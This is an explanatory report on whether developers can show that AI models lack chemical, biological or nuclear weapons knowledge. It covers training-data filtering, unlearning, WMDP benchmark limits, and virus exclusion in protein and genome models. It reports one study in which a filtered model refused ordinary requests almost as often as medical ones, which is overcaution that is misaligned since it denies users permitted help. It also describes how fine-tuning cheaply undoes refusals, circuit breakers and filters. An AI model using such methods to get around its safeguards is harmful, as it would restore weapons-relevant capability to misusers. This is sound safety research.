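# Showing that an AI model lacks dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge

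## What would count as showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge?

Large language models are programs that learn to write by processing vast amounts of text. Some of that text concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and some AI developers try to keep the most hazardous parts out of their models. Some policy proposals go further and would have developers show that a model lacks such knowledge. Both respond to the concern that a model could help people without specialist training obtain or build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites the developer Anthropic, which wrote in 2025 that it could not rule out help of this kind from its model Claude Opus 4.

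It is hard to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, partly because of how models store what they learn and partly because the claim can mean several things. Evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

### How a model acquires knowledge

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words a little more probable. The model acquires facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them individually. For example, training on many sentences about Paris and France makes "Paris" a probable answer to a question about the French capital.

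Models therefore learn facts through repetition. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises the probability the model assigns to it, and that the gain fades as the model forgets. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models, with 360 million parameters, were trained on invented facts that they could not have learned elsewhere. The models improved quickly over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

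So ignorance comes in degrees. A model may retain almost nothing from a hazardous document it processed once, while a filter that misses a small share of the documents on a much-discussed subject may leave enough for the model to learn from. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall grows with both the size of the model and the frequency of the topic, so a filter that keeps a small model ignorant may not do the same for a large one.

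Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can cleanly locate and erase a single piece of information in a trained model's parameters, as one could in a database. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it, which is very expensive. Unlearning is the cheaper alternative, in which the developer alters a finished model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge.

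### Fine-tuning, open weights and refusal

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data. At this stage it learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who has the model's parameters, also called weights, can fine-tune it too.

Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. They can monitor conversations, block harmful ones with separate filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain, and nobody can recall the copies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), argues that monitoring, revocation and output screening all become unenforceable for these models, since each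 assumes the developer still controls the deployment.

Refusal gives little assurance under these conditions. Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse without removing its knowledge, and further fine-tuning can undo the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues report that in earlier work, people could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer (each step is one small update of the model's parameters). In their own experiments, a safeguard added after pretraining broke down under ordinary fine-tuning unrelated to biology. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the same work by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, offers the intuition that a model that knows nothing dangerous is unlikely to be much help even to a user who has got past all its refusals.

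### Four claims

It helps to give the different claims short names: exclusion, absence, inability and refusal.

Exclusion means that the developer did not train the model on the material. The evidence for it consists of records showing which sources went into the training data, what the filter looked for, what it removed and how often it made mistakes, along with some reason to believe that the records describe the model in question. Even perfect records would not show what the model had inferred from the rest of its training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures included people's own photographs of the character. Their example for weapons is high-school chemistry, which contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules.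 A developer who wanted to rule that out would have to remove the curriculum from the training data.

Absence means that the model does not hold the knowledge, wherever it might have come from. To test for this one needs a definition of holding knowledge, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a usable one. Take a question, pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and let some scoring method based on the model rate each answer. The model's knowledge of that question is then

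K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

A K of 1 means perfect knowledge. The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model gives to its words, or internal, based on a simple classifier that reads the model's intermediate computations. Gekhman and colleagues compared the two on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, using three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. Measured knowledge was higher with the internal score in every model, by an average of 40% in relative terms. On 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. These figures may not apply to weapons knowledge or current systems, because the study tested everyday facts on small models from 2024 and the gap varied from 14% in one model to 57% in another. Even so,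 they show that a long run of wrong answers does not establish that a model lacks the knowledge.

Showing that a model's parameters lack dangerous knowledge also would not establish what the model can do. A user can paste the missing information into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool, and the model can then reason about it.

Inability means that nobody can get harmful help from the model by any route. An inability claim needs evidence from people who have tried hard to get such help, using skilful prompting, reference material, tools and further training. Testers call this effort elicitation. It can never be exhaustive, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. For a model with open weights, the claim must also state how much further training it covers, because EleutherAI and others do not expect any filter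 to hold against unlimited retraining on good data. Researchers call the amount of further training needed to undo a safeguard its tamper resistance. It can also be unclear what counts as help. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has most of a recipe and needs one innocuous detail explained. Whether the model has helped depends on what the user knew beforehand, so testers cannot determine it by examining the model alone.

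Refusal means that the model declines to answer. It is the easiest of the four to measure, since a tester can send a few thousand requests and count the refusals. A model that cannot help may still try, and give a confident but wrong answer. Refusal is also poor evidence for the other three, because developers normally train it into models that have the knowledge.

### What a WMDP score measures

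Much of the published evidence rests on a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, lists 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. No questions cover nuclear or radiological weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

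A public exam on how to make weapons would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues therefore asked about proxy knowledge, which is less sensitive material that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. The biology questions cover topics such as the history of bioweapons and the viral vectors used in gene therapy. Experts removed anything they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. Researchers can therefore publish their data and results, but the questions don't measure the hazardous knowledge itself.

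Li and colleagues write that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan, but that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help. Showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge would rely on the inference from a low score, which is weaker than it looks.

One reason is that a model can score badly because it is a weak model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed CBRN material from the training data of a model at Anthropic, and its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above 25%, the rate expected from guessing. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above that rate, so someone who saw only its score might have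 thought the dangerous material had been removed from its training data.

A chance-level score is also an odd standard for ignorance, because multiple-choice tests reward exam technique. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Three other models guessed the right answer to 405 of those questions from the options alone. A model that knows no biology but is good at taking tests could therefore score well above 25%, and a score of 25% may mean that something has disrupted the way the model answers. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside the benchmark lowered one model's biology score from 75.3% to 30.7%. Because the method changed only three layers of the network, they acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

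A tester could conclude that an unlearned model has regained knowledge or still lacks it, depending on how they score its multiple-choice answers. They can take the letter (A to D) to which the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities it gives to the full text of each option. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that after further training, an unlearned model's accuracy returned to its old level on the letter measure but did not recover similarly on the text measure.

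Researchers use the hazardous texts that come with the benchmark as a guide to what to remove, but these texts match the benchmark's questions less closely than one would expect. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether at least one of the longer keywords from each correct answer appeared anywhere in the texts. A keyword appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions, though many of these matches were coincidences, and for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. A developer could therefore remove all of the texts and still leave much of the tested knowledge in place.

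Finally, an overall score can hide a small amount of knowledge. A model that knew the answers to 20 of the 408 chemistry questions and guessed the rest would score just under 29% on average, which is within the range that pure guessing produces on a test of that length. You couldn't tell from the score that the model knew those 20 answers, even if they were the ones that mattered.

### Biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons

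Developers who want a model to lack knowledge of a subject have to separate that subject (the forget domain) from everything the model should still do well (the retain domain). Some subjects are easier to separate cleanly than others.

Biology has a vast open literature, and the same research that could inform a weapon also serves vaccines, diagnostics and treatments. Chan and colleagues argue that suppressing this research indiscriminately would give up a form of biosecurity. Experiments also show the overlap. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, the model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

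Dangerous knowledge may be harder to separate from harmless knowledge in chemistry. Hazardous reactions follow the same principles as those used to make drugs, pesticides and plastics, and Li and colleagues found that questions within one topic, such as synthesis, varied widely in how dangerous they were. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

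Nuclear weapons differ from chemical and biological weapons because the law already keeps some of the knowledge out of public text. In the United States, information known as Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, so a public benchmark could hardly include questions about it. A nuclear weapon also requires fissile material, which inspectors can count. Chan and colleagues note that biological and digital artefacts are far harder to account for, so preventing their misuse depends more on controlling the knowledge.

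The published experiments provide little evidence about chemical knowledge and none about nuclear knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues studied only biology. Chen and colleagues aimed their filter at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, but they report a single pooled result without a separate figure for chemistry, and their benchmark has no nuclear or radiological questions.

A developer can draw on three kinds of evidence to support any of the four claims. Records of the training data are relevant to exclusion. Tests of the model's capabilities are relevant to inability, and a developer can use them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Inspection of the model's internals is relevant to absence, but for now Chan and colleagues expect it to help auditors distinguish suppressed knowledge from removed knowledge, not to certify that the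 knowledge is absent.

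## Does removing hazardous text from training data leave a language model ignorant?

To remove hazardous material from training data, a developer needs a filter, a program that finds it. Developers hope that a model will be ignorant of whatever it never processed, and experiments published since August 2025 partly support this. Small models trained on filtered data do much worse on the removed subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and on some tests they do no better than guessing. But a modest amount of further training restores much of the knowledge, and the few results for large commercial models are less encouraging.

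### How a filter works and what it misses

A filter scores every document in the pretraining data for how likely it is to contain hazardous material. The scoring program can be anything from a keyword search to another language model. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

To test a filter, researchers train one model from scratch on the filtered data and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. They usually replace the removed text with other documents, because a model trained on less text might do worse for that reason alone. If the two models' test results differ by more than chance would explain, the filter probably caused the difference.

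Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes on a large dataset. Suppose a developer has 400 million documents, 0.1% of them are hazardous, and the filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 380,000 | about 4 million |
| Kept | 20,000 | about 396 million |

Fewer than one in eleven of the removed documents is hazardous. The 4 million harmless ones are only 1% of the dataset, but they won't be spread evenly across subjects. A filter for biological weapons will often remove harmless text about virology but rarely text about cooking or tax law, so virology could lose far more than 1% of its text.

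Because models learn through repetition, the remaining 20,000 documents matter most if they repeat the same few facts. The misses are also unlikely to be random, since a filter that handles one language or format badly will keep missing documents of that kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists filtering across languages, media other than text, and model sizes among the unsolved problems.

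Researchers often summarise a filter's accuracy in a single number, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous, with recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 of 1. The filter in the example has a recall of 0.95 and a precision of about 0.09, which gives an F1 of 0.16. On a test set in which half the documents are hazardous, the same filter has a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.97. Hazardous text is rare in real training data, so a filter with an excellent F1 in a laboratory test can still produce a very large number of false alarms in use.

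### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six methods of scoring documents for CBRN material. The one that needed the least compute counted names from a list of hazardous items. Another looked at pairs of neighbouring words. A third used two language models, one of them specialised in hazardous text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the ordinary one. They also gave a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a description of the content they wanted to exclude and had it judge each document. In another method, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

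They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of it that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark of proxy knowledge. The large model scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned one scored 0.94.

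Running the large model over an entire pretraining dataset would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues had the small model scan everything and, in one version, added the large model as a second step. The model trained on the output of this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. To explain this, Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents, and that labelled examples may convey what counts as harmful better than written instructions do. A filter's accuracy on test documents is therefore weak evidence of its effect on a model, and anyone auditing a developer's records also needs results from a model trained on the filtered data.

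The small classifier worked best on its own, and it produced the 33% reduction mentioned earlier. That figure is the fall in WMDP accuracy divided by the unfiltered model's margin over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting the chance score is reasonable, because a model that only guesses will still average about 25%, whatever was filtered out. But a reader who took the 33% reduction as a fall in raw accuracy would expect a score of about 23%, which is worse than guessing. The filtered model kept two thirds of its margin above chance. Each score is uncertain by 0.4 points, so the fall in accuracy could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.7 points.

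Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose at the filtering threshold they chose, and their results for mathematics were noisy. When they filtered more aggressively, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed, but suggested it for future work.

### Filtering more heavily

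O'Brien and colleagues made much less effort to keep harmless text. They filtered only biology text and preferred to remove too much of it rather than too little.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist of about 6,000, which a language model had extracted from the 24,453 documents that accompany the WMDP biology questions. Any document containing at least two of the terms went to the second stage, where a small classifier judged whether it was about the target subject. The word search takes very little computing and cleared more than nine in ten documents, so running the classifier on the rest took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

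The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The last stage of training covered the final 50 billion tokens and used more instructional and specialised text. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the last. Their weak filter is the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the last, where it removed 4.96%. They replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw about as much science as it would have without filtering.

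In a dataset of 400 million documents, a cut of 8.42% removes about 34 million, many times the number of false alarms in the example above.

The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, while both filtered models scored close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers, and the filtered models scored at chance. General knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed, although the strong filter reduced general knowledge slightly. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing a tenth of the training documents had so little effect on these abilities, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

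That conclusion depends on which harmless knowledge they measured. Their test of benign biology used high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. A filter does most of its unintended damage in that overlap, which is also where a working virologist would want help. The finding of no damage therefore covers only the biology that is easier to preserve.

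### How much retraining the filter withstands

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology papers close to the test material, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's processing of unwanted subjects. A circuit-broken model initially scored about as low as the filtered ones, but a small amount of the same fine-tuning returned it to its level before circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

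Filtering therefore gave more than ten times the resistance of the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is still not many, because anyone who can run a hundred could run thousands more for little extra money. They put more weight on the difficulty of assembling good training material, and think that doing so could take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help.

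The computing needed to undo the filtering of an open-weight model is cheap, so the model's protection comes from the scarcity of good data and expertise. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used published running times to estimate that one full fine-tuning run would take close to ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50. They put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100, assuming that the person already has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it. The estimate is based on the largest attack in the original study, which did not quite restore the models to the unfiltered level. A complete recovery might cost somewhat more, but the computing would still be cheap.

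O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether adding false information would help more than just filtering out true information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers in two versions, one with subtle errors and one that was wildly wrong. Mixing these papers into the last stage of training gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The gain probably had another cause than learning real biology, since the papers' biology was false. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the test questions.

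Filtering also did little to stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt, a weakness that matters more as models gain search tools. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the tested combinations of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with hazardous information in the prompt. A co-author wrote in the autumn of 2026 that the paper had perhaps been too optimistic, and that filtering prevents learning but is not enough for a model whose weights are public.

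Other researchers had found that removing toxic text can leave a model no safer, and sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation that would reconcile this with their own results. A model needs no special information to be rude or to comply with a bad request, so it can pick up these tendencies from almost any text. A precise technical fact appears in only a few documents, and without them the model has nothing to learn it from. If they are right, filtering suits weapons knowledge better than most other things developers want to remove. The explanation is still a conjecture, and it fits isolated facts better than it fits skills that a model could assemble from general chemistry.

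### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering by whole document is imprecise. A news article about a drought may contain one sentence on disease, and the filter must keep or remove the whole article. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from snippets quoted in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced them.

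Labelling individual words by hand would be impractical, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" can be a medical term in one sentence and a computing term in the next. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a word they had already labelled. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that could process the full dataset with little compute.

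Rathi and Radford varied the share of text removed from 3% to 50% for models of 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did. The advantage of token filtering grew with size across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their answers to everyday health questions were often nonsense; one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

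The 7,000-fold slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, so it doesn't measure how much the filtered model knows. Filtered models also get better at medicine as they grow, but the gap widens because unfiltered models improve much faster. A large filtered model could therefore know more medicine than a small filtered one while lagging further behind its unfiltered counterpart. Showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge requires measuring its absolute level of knowledge, and the effect of scale on that level is less reassuring than the 7,000-fold figure suggests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly thorough filtering.

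At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing an unlearning method applied after training, and filtering's advantage over unlearning was greater in larger models. But as a share of their original training, larger models needed less fine-tuning to match unfiltered models of the same size, whichever safeguard they had.

Rathi and Radford also examined whether a model ignorant of a subject might be harder to control because it would not recognise when to refuse. Models trained with medical words removed learned to refuse health questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. They think a model can tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, and that this is enough for it to refuse. If so, it would struggle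 with finer distinctions within the removed subject, and their tests suggest that it does.

In their experiments, poor labels weakened the filter, but lowering its threshold made up for much of that. The lower threshold also removed more harmless text and required more computing.

### Training against the removed text

Filtered documents are normally discarded, but in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of them to suppress knowledge. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the test subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the text, and trained normally on the rest. After every 50 steps, they added one reversed step, which makes the correct next word less probable, on the most strongly medical part of the removed text. Because this suppression runs throughout pretraining, the model develops its other abilities in a way that accommodates it.

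They then counted how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The results below are for models of about a billion parameters.

| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
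| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression over plain filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model (113 million parameters) to 20 times in the largest. General ability hardly declined. Performance in biology did decline, though much less than in medicine.

The absolute amounts are tiny. At perhaps 10,000 tokens to a research paper, 2.09 million tokens is around 200 papers, and 0.10 million is about ten. Glarou and Jaggi note that every method failed within a small budget, and that even suppression failed after 0.01% as much text as the model had trained on. Filtering withstood 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study but failed after 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, probably in large part because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting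 medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer questions. On medical questions in Glarou and Jaggi's study, the suppressed models still scored lower than the document-filtered ones at the end of a much longer attack, although by then token filtering had become as effective as suppression.

Before any fine-tuning, their billion-parameter model with unlearning did worse on medical questions than the one with suppression, so a tester would have judged it more ignorant. But it then recovered with about a fourteenth as much text as the other model needed. A low test score is therefore not enough to certify ignorance, because only an attempt at retraining shows how easily a model can regain the knowledge.

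Suppression makes filter errors more harmful. The model may be trained against a harmless document that the filter wrongly flags, and it still learns from a hazardous document that the filter misses. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used models of at most about a billion parameters. They do not claim that the trend will hold for larger models or for truly hazardous subjects.

### What developers of large models report

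All of these models are far smaller than the ones that worry governments. There is less evidence for larger models, and none of it comes from comparing two models trained identically except for the removal of hazardous text.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, with the CBRN filter it had built for the earlier GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. When neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

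This negative result is real but narrow. Halving the biology data is a mild intervention, because a model that encounters a fact 500 times instead of 1,000 will probably still learn it. The two models also differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't measure how gpt-oss would have done without the CBRN filter. Wallace and colleagues see an encouraging possibility that, if having half the biology text made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by quickly adding more.

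The most recent figures from a developer concern hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays the same Reuters reporting, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. The model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still outperformed its predecessor.

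A model that succeeds four times in five is not ignorant. The comparison is also a poor test of filtering before pretraining. The new model has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and that base had presumably already learned a good deal about software flaws. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, so the result may not carry over to weapons knowledge.

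Anthropic has given the fullest reasons for deciding against filtering out text on chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse there, set them out in a post on X. He granted the method's main attraction, which is that a model without the knowledge could not help even someone who had got past its refusals or stolen its weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the effect on what its models could do was relatively small, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that more research could improve those results, but that success would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

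Wei also expected the method to become less effective as models rely more on research with tools and less on what they have learned. Anthropic prefers separate classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. It can update these classifiers when someone finds a way around them. Wei acknowledged that the balance could be different for subjects with little legitimate use.

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. Wei had given no figures, so O'Brien asked how much knowledge of related subjects had been lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a more careful filter, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field. In his own experiments,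 replacing them with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge. He also wanted to know whether the tests resembled textbook questions or the longer practical tasks that experts design, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wei reports that narrow filtering has small effects, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues published, and the near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance* came from a filter that removed about one document in twelve. Both results are consistent with the view that a filter has to remove a lot of text to work. The disagreement is over what else a model loses when that much text is removed. The public tests can't settle this because they measure knowledge of college biology, not usefulness in a laboratory.

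The case for filtering also depends on whether the developer publishes its model's weights. Anthropic keeps its weights private and can watch how people use its models, so it has other safeguards it could use instead of filtering. A company that publishes its weights has no such alternatives. O'Brien suggested that a developer with private weights could avoid much of the downside of filtering by offering two models. Nearly everyone would use the filtered model, and registered biologists would have access to a second version trained further on the removed material.

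Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own models' weights, is more cautious. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes reducing dangerous knowledge through data curation or later training as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

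The missing experiment is to train pairs of models, identical except that one model's training data is filtered, at a range of sizes that extends to much larger models. Each pair would then be tested on practical scientific work, both hazardous and harmless. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI had wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power, and he urged Anthropic to publish if it had already done such a study.

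## Does withholding virus data work for biological models?

Biological sequences are easier to filter than text because public databases already record which organism each sequence came from, whereas a text filter has to classify each document by topic. A developer who wants to keep a model from learning about viruses can leave out every sequence labelled as viral.

### Protein and genome models

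A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string, using one letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters from the rest. It learns which amino acids tend to occur together and which positions evolution rarely changes. Genome models do much the same with the four letters of DNA, usually by predicting the next letter.

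A trained model can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, because mutations to which it assigns a low probability are often ones that natural selection has removed. Some models can also generate new sequences. *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's introduction to its protein model, describes a new fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58% similar to the closest known one.

These abilities are useful in work on viruses. EvolutionaryScale gives the example of BioNTech and InstaDeep, which adapted an earlier model from the same family to watch for dangerous COVID variants. The adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. But a model that can recognise a more dangerous variant might also help someone design one.

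The labels make it simpler to define which data to exclude, but they are imperfect. When Maiwald and colleagues sorted viruses by the hosts they infect, they had to match nine entries on official lists of dangerous pathogens by hand. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. Some viral proteins closely resemble proteins from cellular organisms, so a model can learn something about viruses from sequences that carry no viral label.

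### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners, with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers included the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria but left out those of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. They published the weights, code and training data, so outsiders can check what is missing.

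Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report three signs that excluding viruses from the training data worked. The model predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. However, nobody trained a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so it is unclear how much of this weakness the exclusion caused. Brixi and colleagues also warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

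Fine-tuning restored at least some of the excluded knowledge. After Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it was better at predicting other human viruses that it had not trained on (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that some of the excluded knowledge could be recovered in under an hour on a single chip. The study it summarises, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also reports that a simple classifier could read some information about viruses from the model's internal activity without any fine-tuning. Evo 2's random output therefore did not prove that it had learned nothing relevant.

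ESM3-open is the small public version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters. Its developers removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data. These were viral proteins, proteins from organisms on the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and anything that closely matched either group. The developers also deleted 14% of the keywords that users can put in a prompt, because they were associated with viruses or toxins.

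Unlike the Evo 2 team, they trained a comparison model of the same size without the exclusions. They then had both models rank mutations by their effect and compared the rankings with laboratory results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. On viral proteins, the exclusions lowered the correlation from 0.28 to 0.17, about the same as using a generic table of how readily one amino acid substitutes for another. On other proteins, it fell only from 0.46 to 0.45.

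The developers concluded that ESM3-open had essentially no information about how the tested families of viral proteins evolve. But it could still predict the three-dimensional structure of viral proteins almost as well as the comparison model, scoring 0.56 against 0.60, probably because a model can learn much about how proteins fold from non-viral examples.

Other developers have trained models on virus data, so someone who wants a model with knowledge of viruses might not have to undo anyone's filter. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built specifically for viruses. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* presents models trained on viruses that include human pathogens. Their developers argue that these models are much less risky than Evo because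 they produce numerical summaries for analysis rather than new sequences.

### A controlled experiment

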